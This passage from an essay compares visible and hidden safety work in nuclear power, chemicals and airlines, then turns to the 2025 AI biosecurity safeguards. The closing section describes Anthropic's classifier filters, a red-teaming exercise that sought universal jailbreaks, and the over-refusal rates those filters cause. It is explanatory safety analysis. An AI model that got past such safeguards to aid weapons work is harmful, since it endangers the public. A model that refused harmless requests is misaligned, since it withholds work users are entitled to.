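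Devanney argues that this shared liability produced INPO. It probably contributed but is unlikely to have been the main cause. Insurers had $140 million available for Three Mile Island and paid out about half, so other utilities never had to contribute. The Act had also been in force since 1957, but the utilities did not set up joint inspections until after the accident. A ban on nuclear power, or public opposition strong enough to stop new plants, could have cost them far more than the capped charge.

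### Emergency drills and advertising

The industry and its regulator also took measures that the public could see. Utilities advertised the benefits of nuclear power, and plants prepared for emergencies in ways that people living nearby could notice. The NRC's *3Q/2008 ROP Performance Indicators Summary* gave figures for individual plants on emergency drills, public alert systems, shutdowns and leaks. These figures were public, unlike INPO's grades.

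Emergency planning can reduce the number of people exposed to radiation after a reactor core melts, though it cannot prevent the melting. It may not make residents feel safer, since siren tests remind them that they might one day have to leave. Good evidence on how drills or advertising affected public opinion is scarce. The oil spill commission wrote that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades, so neither the visible measures nor the better safety record had restored the growth the industry wanted. High costs may also have discouraged utilities from building, so the lack of growth is weak evidence about whether the measures reassured the public.

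### What was left undone

Secrecy kept some safety information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC chose not to publish a notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. They dropped it when INPO sent out its own report. The NRC was issuing about 90 such notices a year, and the public could still find many of the basic facts in the reports that plants must file after an incident. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections at the time.

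INPO defended secrecy by arguing that staff would be less candid if their words might become public. Its officials also told GAO that a utility facing public criticism would concentrate on meeting the minimum requirements instead of aiming higher. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only the visible part of a job. INPO's argument is also convenient for companies that would rather not publish their failings. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry could judge it impartially, and said that INPO had not inspected some plants rigorously enough.

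Workers discovered the most serious failure in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant that had narrowly avoided an accident before Three Mile Island. Leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it wasn't designed for that purpose. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since 1979.

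There had been many warning signs. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. At least 11 times, managers postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. During a shutdown in 2000, workers removed the equipment for cleaning the lid after a day, partly because of the schedule, even though some acid remained. The number of engineers fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

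The task force concluded that the plant, the NRC and the industry had all failed to learn from earlier leaks, and that the damage was preventable. The NRC had rated the owner a "good performer" and inspected it less as a result. The task force also criticised "third-party reviews" in which reviewers had noted the leaks without connecting the signs, though it did not name INPO there. But the corrosion probably began around 1996, and INPO's normal schedule would have brought its inspectors to the plant about three times before 2002, without their visits preventing the damage.

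Davis-Besse also shows a weakness in the industry's favourite statistics, because a reactor lid can corrode for years without causing an unplanned shutdown, while stopping to investigate costs money. Other slow work was underfunded too. In the mid-1990s, when unplanned shutdowns were becoming rare, the watchdog group POGO's report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had yet to make. There is little sign that plants had spent the money on advertising or emergency drills instead, and managers were more often protecting production.

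### Why fear led to hidden work

Public fear threatened the utilities with closure. Advertising might improve the industry's image for a time, but another meltdown would undo it, so only preventing accidents could remove the threat for long. In the worked example, this corresponds to a high value of s, the share of the harm that falls on the firm. Each utility also bore part of the harm from the others' accidents.

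INPO made hidden safety work visible to a small audience that understood it. Chief executives could not take credit for good safety when their peers knew it was poor. Much of the work also paid for itself, because a reactor that shuts down less often sells more electricity. The system worked less well where safety and production conflicted, as at Davis-Besse.

### Would one AI company's accident threaten its rivals?

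AI companies are in a similar position to the utilities in some ways. Pollsters find public distrust of AI companies as a group, and a disaster at one of them could lead to laws that restrict them all. There are also fewer leading AI developers than the 26 utilities whose chief executives met in INPO's private room.

AI companies' financial interests are less closely tied than those of reactor owners. No US law makes AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents, as Price-Anderson does for reactors, and they do not depend on a single mutual insurer that requires inspections. They also compete for the same customers. In 1979 most people could not switch electricity suppliers after an accident, but a business that stops trusting one AI company can buy from another. A rival's accident may therefore bring an AI company new customers as well as new restrictions. When competition reached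 the electricity industry in the 1990s, the NRC (1996) told INPO's members in a speech that it was a new challenge for both organisations.

Companies that compete can still cooperate. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how in 2006 an Exelon manager spent a week helping a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor, with reactor control. Reactors use a small number of well-known designs, so a lesson from one plant often applies to another. AI companies, however, change their systems quickly and guard their methods, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets.

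The oil spill commission faced similar objections about oil companies, which feared exposing confidential technology and breaking competition law. It still recommended that they create a safety institute, with protection for trade secrets, because one company's blowout had hurt them all. AI executives would have the same reason to inspect one another's companies if they expected the new restrictions after a rival's accident to harm them more than the new business helped them.

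## The chemical industry's safety programme after Bhopal

Chemical companies, like nuclear utilities, found that one firm's disaster could turn the public against all of them. They responded with Responsible Care, a programme far more visible than INPO's secret inspections but much less strictly enforced. Economists could study its effects because US plants must report serious accidents and toxic emissions.

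On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the number of deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates are higher. It is the deadliest industrial accident on record. The leak had most of the qualities that make people dread a hazard, since it killed thousands at once and the plant's neighbours had no control over the danger.

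### Why the companies acted together

The industry was already unpopular. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. A company could do little about this alone. When Dow Canada surveyed people in the early 1980s, those within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, but people further away judged it by the industry as a whole.

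The chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada before Bhopal. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004), the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, after a factory explosion at Seveso in Italy and other accidents. Several companies hesitated to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, a poll showing widespread distrust of the industry, together with Bhopal, persuaded the association to make signing a condition of membership. The association also hoped to prevent stricter regulation. Fear of the industry therefore prompted the programme, which Bhopal then strengthened.

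The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in 1988. By then a second Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, had also leaked.

### What members promised

The Canadian association turned its statement into six codes with 152 elements, covering activities from research to hazardous waste. Outside experts and environmental and labour advocates commented on the drafts. The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Its codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale.

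The American codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

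The public could see the outreach much more easily than the engineering. The first American code covered community awareness and emergency response. Companies gave thousands of plant tours under it, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. By 1998, only two companies had left the Canadian association over Responsible Care. The association asked one to leave for neglecting public outreach, and the other left because it disagreed with the programme's advertising.

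Many plants were not even as open as they had promised to be. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, an American advocacy organisation. In 1992 the group phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. When the group repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

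### Reassuring investors but not the public

Barnett and King looked to the stock market for signs that Responsible Care had reassured investors. They measured how the share prices of other chemical firms moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. After the programme began, it cost them almost nothing.

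The programme may have had this effect without making plants safer. Barnett and King suggest that openness before and after an accident made people less likely to punish the whole industry. Memories of Bhopal were also fading, although the time since the disaster did not explain the pattern in their tests. Investors may simply have stopped expecting each accident to lead to new laws.

Moffet and colleagues found wide agreement that relations with people living near Canadian plants had improved, but the association's polls still showed low public confidence in the industry. In a 1999 survey, people thought the industry did at best a fair job of minimising risks to health and the environment.

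### Slower progress on pollution

King and Lenox made the first large test of the programme's effect on harm. They took the emissions that about 3,600 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

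Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection from criticism and then made less effort.

The evidence that members made slower progress is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were making progress, but there is no sign that the programme caused it.

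### Two studies with opposite results

Two studies estimated the effects of membership of the programme from 1988 to 2001. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3 per cent. A different method gave a cut of 0.66 per 100 plants. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

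Both studies had to account for companies choosing whether to join. In slides about the accident study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. An accident counted if it killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Companies with more dangerous plants may have been keener to join, so members' higher rate does not show that the programme was harmful.

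One way round the problem is to find an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on its accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies had to cut these pollutants anyway, so a company with a high share could join at little extra cost. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

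effect of membership = difference in accident rates ÷ difference in membership rates

Suppose that 40 per cent of plants belong to the programme where the share is high and 30 per cent where it is low, and that the two groups have 1.2 and 1.4 accidents per 100 plants. Dividing the gap of 0.2 accidents by the gap of 0.1 in membership gives an estimate of two accidents prevented for every 100 member plants. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any error in the accident gap by ten. If the first group would have had 0.1 fewer accidents per 100 plants for some other reason, the programme prevented only one accident for every 100 member plants, half the estimate.

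The study used a more elaborate model that estimates joining and accidents together, but the model relies on the same assumption. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran defend the assumption by noting that equipment for cleaning a plant's exhaust differs from equipment for preventing explosions or falls, and that separate agencies regulate the two. Companies with a high share of hazardous pollutants may still have used safer or more dangerous processes.

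Their other method, matching, compares accidents at each member plant with accidents at non-member plants that looked equally likely to join, based on their recorded characteristics. It doesn't need an instrumental variable, but it can't account for dangers missing from the records. If members' plants were more dangerous in unrecorded ways, matching would understate how many accidents the programme prevented.

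The two estimates differ so much because they imply different answers to the question of how members would have fared outside the programme. Adding the matching estimate to members' actual rate suggests that they would have had about 2.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. The other model attributes much more hidden danger to them, and puts the rate at 4.31, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Its estimates for members, in accidents per 100 plants a year, were:

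| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Leaks, fires, explosions and accidents involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first two rows cannot both be right. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so members could not have had 6.70 of them and only 4.31 accidents altogether. The reductions in these two rows are also statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. The smaller matching estimate is therefore a safer guide to the size of any benefit. Even a benefit of that size would save about $180 million a year, at $26 million of property damage per accident.

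For pollution, the economists used other instruments, including the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure over a New Jersey plant made Dow more likely to join, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, even though that pressure gave Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana.

This result also changed with the method. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the average effect on pollution per employee was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a 2 per cent cut to a 12 per cent rise. Some variants of the analysis showed a rise of 7 to 9 per cent. In the raw figures, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year and non-members' by 2.6 per cent. The studies are therefore a better reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution than to believe that it increased it.

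### Compulsory outside certification

Many critics blamed the lack of independent checks. The Canadian association had introduced external verification in 1994, and its members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999. But new laws and government programmes contributed to that fall. The American association made outside certification compulsory from 2005 and required every member to complete a first round by the end of 2007.

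Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 plants before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2010 and non-members to account for industry-wide trends. They found no significant effect. But the data contained only 150 accidents, and the margin of error includes a cut of about 0.4 accidents per 100 plants a year, roughly half of members' average rate. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), used 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

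Certification does not appear to have reduced pollution either. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported preliminary results showing no significant change in members' emissions, though Li and colleagues cite an earlier draft that found a decline. The final version (Vidovic and colleagues, 2019), based on 821 plants, found no discernible effect on average.

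The results may have been disappointing because certifiers checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Certification also came late. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 but 75 per cent by 2002, so non-members had to do much of the same work. That could also be why Li and colleagues found that membership itself had no effect on accidents after 1995.

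The American Chemistry Council now reports that its members are three times safer than other chemical companies, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. Like the raw accident figures from the 1990s, this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from membership and how much from the kind of company that joins.

### Did dread decide which harm fell?

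If membership did reduce accidents but not pollution, one explanation is that companies addressed the harm people dreaded and neglected the harm people noticed less. Bhopal had made people afraid of sudden disasters, and the programme's first American code covered emergencies. Illness from years of emissions develops more slowly and is harder to trace to a particular plant.

But the public could see how much plants polluted, because the government had been publishing each plant's toxic emissions since the late 1980s. King and Lenox say that public concern about the industry's environmental record had historically focused on these emissions. An outsider could look up a plant's emissions more easily than judge its process safety. Accident figures are also an imperfect measure of what people feared after Bhopal, because the data count deaths and injuries among workers, whereas Bhopal's gas killed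 people in the surrounding city.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to cost. An accident destroys the company's equipment and raises its insurance and liability costs. Barnett and King found that an average accident also reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4 per cent, and a worker's death reduced it by a further 2.6 per cent. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, but cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. In the worked example's terms, the company bore a large share of the harm from accidents and a small share of the harm from pollution.

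Dread and cost are hard to separate as explanations because dreaded accidents are usually expensive. Falls and other routine injuries would be a better test because they cost companies money without frightening the public. If the programme prevented them as effectively as it prevented leaks and explosions, cost would be the better explanation. The published estimates cannot show whether it did, because the figures for leaks and explosions are inconsistent with the total.

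The contrast may also result from fragile methods. In the 2017 appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li and colleagues examined later data and found that companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to belong to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found the opposite, and their accident estimate depends on the link between pollutant share and membership. The two studies use different periods and samples, so the later finding does not refute the earlier study, but it makes the large accident estimate harder to trust.

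If the contrast is real, cost explains it more convincingly, because that explanation holds even if people noticed the pollution. Dread still helps to explain why the industry created the programme and put so much effort into outreach. There is no good evidence that companies paid for the tours and advertisements by spending less on pollution control. It is clearer that, for more than fifteen years, the American association asked the public to trust its members without requiring independent checks or a specific cut in emissions.

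## Pan Am's visible security before the Lockerbie bombing

Airlines share a reputation too, because one company's crash can make people nervous about flying with any of them. For decades they responded to this fear mostly by not mentioning danger. Pan Am, a large American airline with many transatlantic flights, broke with this practice in 1986 by advertising its security. By December 1988, it had given up a security check that its passengers never saw. That month, a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground.

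### Selling flights without mentioning danger

In *Commercial pacification*, the historian Richard Popp describes how American advertisers between the 1920s and the 1970s treated the fear of flying as a marketing problem, and thought of it as feminine or as a sign of immaturity. By the 1930s, airlines followed unwritten rules to keep mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because any of these might remind people of crashes. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports these rules and contrasts the airlines' habit with Anthropic's public warnings about AI.

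Airlines reassured people indirectly. According to Time's *Transport Airwomen*, Boeing Air Transport hired eight stewardesses in 1930 on the theory that men would be ashamed to look scared in front of them. Time's *Transport Low Level* explains that airlines also avoided calling a rival's route dangerous, since a customer who heard that might take the train. When American Airlines broke this custom by telling the public it was safer, United disputed the claim in a large newspaper advertisement.

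Airlines were never completely silent about safety. Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, writes that early airlines often mentioned safety because they had to persuade people to try flying at all. *Why safety isn't safe*, a post on the blog Fly the Branded Skies, describes advertisements from the 1930s and 1940s that boasted of safety records. The unwritten rules may therefore have applied more to alarming pictures than to claims of a good record. But when Pacific Air Lines tried a more honest approach in a full-page advertisement in 1967, two of its marketing executives lost their jobs within days.

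The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989) gives two reasons for airlines' reluctance to advertise their safety. The first is that repeated assurances make passengers wonder why they need so much convincing. This fits the experiments in which precautions against mobile phone radiation made people slightly more worried. The second is that an airline that has boasted about safety looks worse after an accident than one that said nothing.

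### The Alert programme

Pan Am's security programme had at least two causes, customers' fear of terrorism and stricter regulation. After hijackers seized a TWA flight from Athens in 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required American airlines to follow "extraordinary security" procedures at certain airports, which by mid-1986 included Frankfurt and London Heathrow. In the spring of 1986, the Los Angeles Times article *$5 on Transatlantic Flights* reported that Pan Am wanted to add a $5 security surcharge to each one-way transatlantic ticket. The airline's chief operating officer said it needed the money partly for procedures urged by the FAA, and that strong security would not put travellers off.

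That June, Pan Am advertised a security programme called Alert. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which investigated the bombing, quotes the airline's promise to screen passengers, employees, baggage and aircraft "with unrelenting thoroughness", using its own "highly trained experts". Around the same time, Pan Am hired the consulting firm K.P.I. to review its security. K.P.I. reported in September that someone could slip an extra bag into the system at Frankfurt and onto a plane, and that only "good fortune" had prevented an act of terrorism. The consultants said that senior managers would not let them present the report to the board. Pan Am's chief executive replied that the firm had been seeking a lucrative contract, and that the airline eventually carried out most of the recommendations within its control at Frankfurt.

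The most colourful stories about Alert are less reliable. They come from a television film, *The Tragedy of Flight 103*, which The Holmes Report's *TV Docudrama Reopens Pan Am's Wounds* (1991) describes. The film shows Pan Am launching the programme at New York's JFK airport with untrained dogs because it has no trained ones, and putting the surcharge into its general funds. The producers admitted that some scenes were speculation but did not say which. Pan Am's head of communications, Jeffrey Kriendler, confirmed that there were dogs at the launch, but the magazine does not quote him on whether they could find explosives. He also said that Pan Am had spent far more on security than the surcharge raised, but the magazine printed no figures to confirm or refute this.

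The commission's chapter on Flight 103 contains better evidence that parts of the programme were for show, though it doesn't mention the dogs or the surcharge. FAA inspectors who visited Heathrow a month after the bombing wrote that Alert's staff were there more "for the show" than to do thorough work. Alert's staff at Frankfurt had little training. The person who X-rayed transferred bags for Flight 103 had started work seven weeks earlier and had trained for half a day with a colleague and a few hours with a supervisor.

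### Matching bags to passengers

A terrorist who does not want to die can check in a suitcase containing a bomb and then stay off the plane. Bag matching is meant to prevent this. Before departure, the airline compares the bags in the hold with the passengers who have boarded. If a bag's owner is missing, staff must find and remove the bag. Under the FAA's rules for Frankfurt and Heathrow in 1988, the airline could load it again only after opening and searching it.

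Passengers don't see the benefit of bag matching and notice it only when it keeps everyone on the plane waiting at the gate. Matching was especially slow for interline bags, which arrive on another airline's flight and go straight to the next plane. Pan Am often had no record of these bags or their owners until the passengers checked in at Frankfurt, and connections could be tight.

Matching bags to passengers cannot stop every bomb. In April 1986, a woman was about to board an Israeli El Al flight at Heathrow with a suitcase from her fiancé, not knowing that it contained a bomb. Matching would have let the suitcase through because she was travelling with it, but security staff found the bomb during passenger screening. Questioning passengers worked in this case, and it is much more visible than matching bags.

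### What Pan Am did at Frankfurt

In early 1987, Pan Am bought more equipment and began to X-ray every interline bag. A year later, its security managers in London and Frankfurt asked headquarters whether they still had to match those bags to passengers. One of them, Alan Berwick, wrote that he was "very much aware of the limitations of the X-ray equipment" and of its operators. Daniel Sonesen, a security official at headquarters, answered by telex on 28 March 1988 that an FAA director had accepted X-rays as an alternative to searching bags. Sonesen wrote "we go!!!!!" for cases where an interline passenger failed to appear and the bag was already on board.

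From then on, Pan Am loaded interline bags at Frankfurt without matching them to passengers or opening them. Airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect Semtex, the plastic explosive that investigators think the Lockerbie bombers used. In October 1988, German police found a bomb built into a Toshiba radio cassette player. The FAA warned airlines on 18 November that X-rays would probably miss such a device, and told them to match bags rigorously. Pan Am's security chief for West Germany, Martin Huebner, was on holiday and found the warning ten days later. He passed it to Alert, but Pan Am did not change how it handled interline bags.

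Pan Am did respond to a more frightening and specific warning. On 5 December, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt. The airline began special checks on Finnish women connecting there. Finnish police soon judged the call unreliable, and later investigations found no link between it and the bombing.

### What the inquiry and the court concluded

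On 21 December, the X-ray operator at Frankfurt listed 13 interline items for Flight 103, but other records account for only 12. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism could not say whether the thirteenth contained the bomb. A baggage container also stood open and unguarded at Heathrow for half an hour, which no FAA rule prohibited. The commission concluded that stricter security might have prevented the bombing, but that nobody could be sure which procedure would have stopped it until investigators knew how the bomb got on board.

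In court, lawyers for the victims' families argued that the suitcase had travelled from Malta to Frankfurt without a passenger and that Pan Am had then transferred it to Flight 103, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988, In re*. In July 1992, a jury found that Pan Am and Alert had committed "wilful misconduct" and that this was a substantial factor in the disaster. The appeals court upheld the verdict on liability. By 1996, the airline defendants had resolved more than 250 cases for over $500 million, according to *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie*, a page by Kreindler, a law firm that represented the families. The firm adds that criminal investigators also traced the suitcase to Malta.

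If that is right, matching would have revealed a bag without an owner. The rules at the time would have allowed Pan Am to fly the bag after searching it, and a searcher might have missed a bomb inside a radio. The commission points out that Pan Am would have left a locked bag behind. Matching would therefore have greatly improved the chances of stopping this bomb, but would not have guaranteed it.

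Matching bags to passengers also needed no new technology. The FAA required complete matching soon after the bombing, and Pan Am introduced it at Frankfurt on 4 January 1989. The FAA also announced that airlines would have to buy 150 machines for detecting explosives, at an estimated cost of $175 million. The commission watched one in use and urged the FAA to postpone the plan, because the machines could reliably detect only bombs at least twice as heavy as the one at Lockerbie.

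### Was the rule unclear?

Pan Am argued in its defence that the FAA had approved the change. Sonesen testified that Raymond Salazar, the FAA's director of civil aviation security, had accepted X-rays at an industry meeting in October 1987. Salazar denied approving them for high-risk airports, and the commission did not decide whom to believe.

There was some room for confusion because a new international standard, which Salazar had supported, allowed airlines to X-ray unaccompanied bags. But the FAA's written programme kept the stricter rule for airports such as Frankfurt. Sonesen conceded under further questioning that he did not believe Salazar had mentioned an exception for those airports. Representatives of other airlines at the meetings did not remember one either. Pan Am asked for written exemptions on other matters in 1988, but not on this one. Another American airline asked for permission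 to X-ray some unaccompanied bags at Frankfurt, and the FAA refused, though only after the bombing.

The FAA's conduct helps Pan Am's case. Its inspectors visited Frankfurt twice and Heathrow once between April and December 1988 without citing the airline for failing to match bags to passengers. The inspector who came to Frankfurt in October knew that Pan Am was relying on X-rays. He wrote that "tenuous threads of luck" were holding the system together, yet concluded that it met the minimum requirements. Even after the bombing, the FAA did not include the failure to match bags in its formal charges.

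The jury's verdict does not settle how honest Pan Am's misunderstanding was, because the trial judge excluded evidence that the FAA had waived the rule orally, as well as British regulations that accepted X-rays. Even if the mistake was honest in March, it is a poor excuse for Pan Am's conduct in December, because by then the FAA had warned in writing that X-rays would probably miss a bomb hidden in a radio and that airlines should match bags to passengers.

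The claim that other airlines were no better is harder to judge. *The Holmes Report* wrote in 1991 that many security experts thought Pan Am had done more than most competitors to combat terrorism. But in June 1989, an FAA inspector rated the security of four other American airlines at Frankfurt "good" and Pan Am's "totally unsatisfactory". The other airlines had also had nearly six months to improve since the bombing, so these ratings are better evidence that Pan Am was slow to improve than that its security had been the worst before the attack.

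### Did the advertising cause the neglect?

Passengers could see the advertisements and the extra security at check-in, while only Pan Am's staff and FAA inspectors were in a position to know about the missing bag match. Pan Am had replaced the match with a faster and weaker check, X-raying bags on the loading ramp, mainly to avoid delays. Both checks were hidden from passengers, so the switch doesn't show that Pan Am favored security its customers would notice. FAA officials later told the airline that getting flights out seemed to matter more at Frankfurt than security, and some of its security staff said they were forbidden to hold up a flight.

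Huebner reported in October 1988 that managers were also keeping security staff to a minimum for financial reasons. Alert had fewer than 70 employees at Frankfurt that year, and about 200 by 1990. There is no evidence that Pan Am cut security jobs to pay for its advertising, but the advertising may have done damage by leading passengers and managers to think that the airline had dealt with the problem. One bereaved relative wrote in the Los Angeles Times piece *Give Air Travelers a Fighting Chance Against Terrorism* that families had assumed baggage checks were at least adequate, but did not attribute this to Pan Am's advertisements.

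The law also weakened the incentive to prevent a disaster. An international treaty limited an airline's liability to $75,000 per passenger unless it was guilty of wilful misconduct. For the 243 passengers on Flight 103, that comes to about $18 million, less than 4 per cent of what the airline defendants eventually had to pay. An airline that expected the limit to hold would have expected to pay for only a small share of the harm (a low s in the worked example).

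Senior managers were also not paying attention to security. Inspectors kept finding serious security failures at Frankfurt until September 1989, when the head of the FAA met Pan Am's chief executive. A team of executives flew out that evening, and within a week the airline had corrected every failure the inspectors had identified.

Pan Am's case shows that an airline can advertise thorough security while neglecting a basic check, but not how often this happens. People know the details because the plane blew up. An airline that advertised as heavily but handled baggage carefully would have attracted no inquiry. The discount airline Kiwi advertised a "perfect safety record" in the mid-1990s, and the FAA shut it down a few years later for safety violations, but people remember Kiwi, too, because its failures became public. El Al, by contrast, had conspicuous guards, long check-in times and an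 excellent reputation for security. A fair test would compare many airlines' advertising with what inspectors found before any accident.

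## Safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons

A biological attack is easy to dread because it could kill many people without warning. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced some of their costliest product safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone carry one out. Users see part of these safeguards when a model declines to answer, but other parts are hidden, as Pan Am's baggage checks were.

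### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework ties levels of protection to what a model can do. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not established whether the model needed them. But Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on weapons-related tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it could give such help. The company released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections.

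The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that check users' requests and Claude's replies as they appear and block those that seem to help with a weapon. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic could exempt organisations from some of the classifiers after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. Slower automated checks looked for harmful conversations the classifiers had missed. Outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting weaknesses.

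Anthropic also made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, because a thief could run the model without any filters. Its announcement listed more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Readers of the announcement could not check how well these controls worked.

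### OpenAI's precaution

OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, when it released a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and run programs for users. OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. The decision activated further safeguards, including conversation filters and action against suspicious accounts. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model externally, and OpenAI offered rewards for reports of weaknesses. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

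A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, also titled *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that the new model performed much like earlier ones on OpenAI's tests. It also complained that OpenAI had not said whether its security met the standard for this level, and that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

The precaution attracted alarming publicity. Fortune (2025) wrote that the new product could book travel, make slides and "just maybe, build a biological weapon". One article cannot show how the public felt, but Fortune took the precaution as a sign of danger, as many people did in the mobile phone experiments.

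### What the filters block and what they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built its filters. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then produces many examples of each, and the researchers use these to train the filters.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, produced these results:

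| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks refused | 14% | more than 95% |
| Extra refusals in ordinary use | – | 0.38 percentage points |
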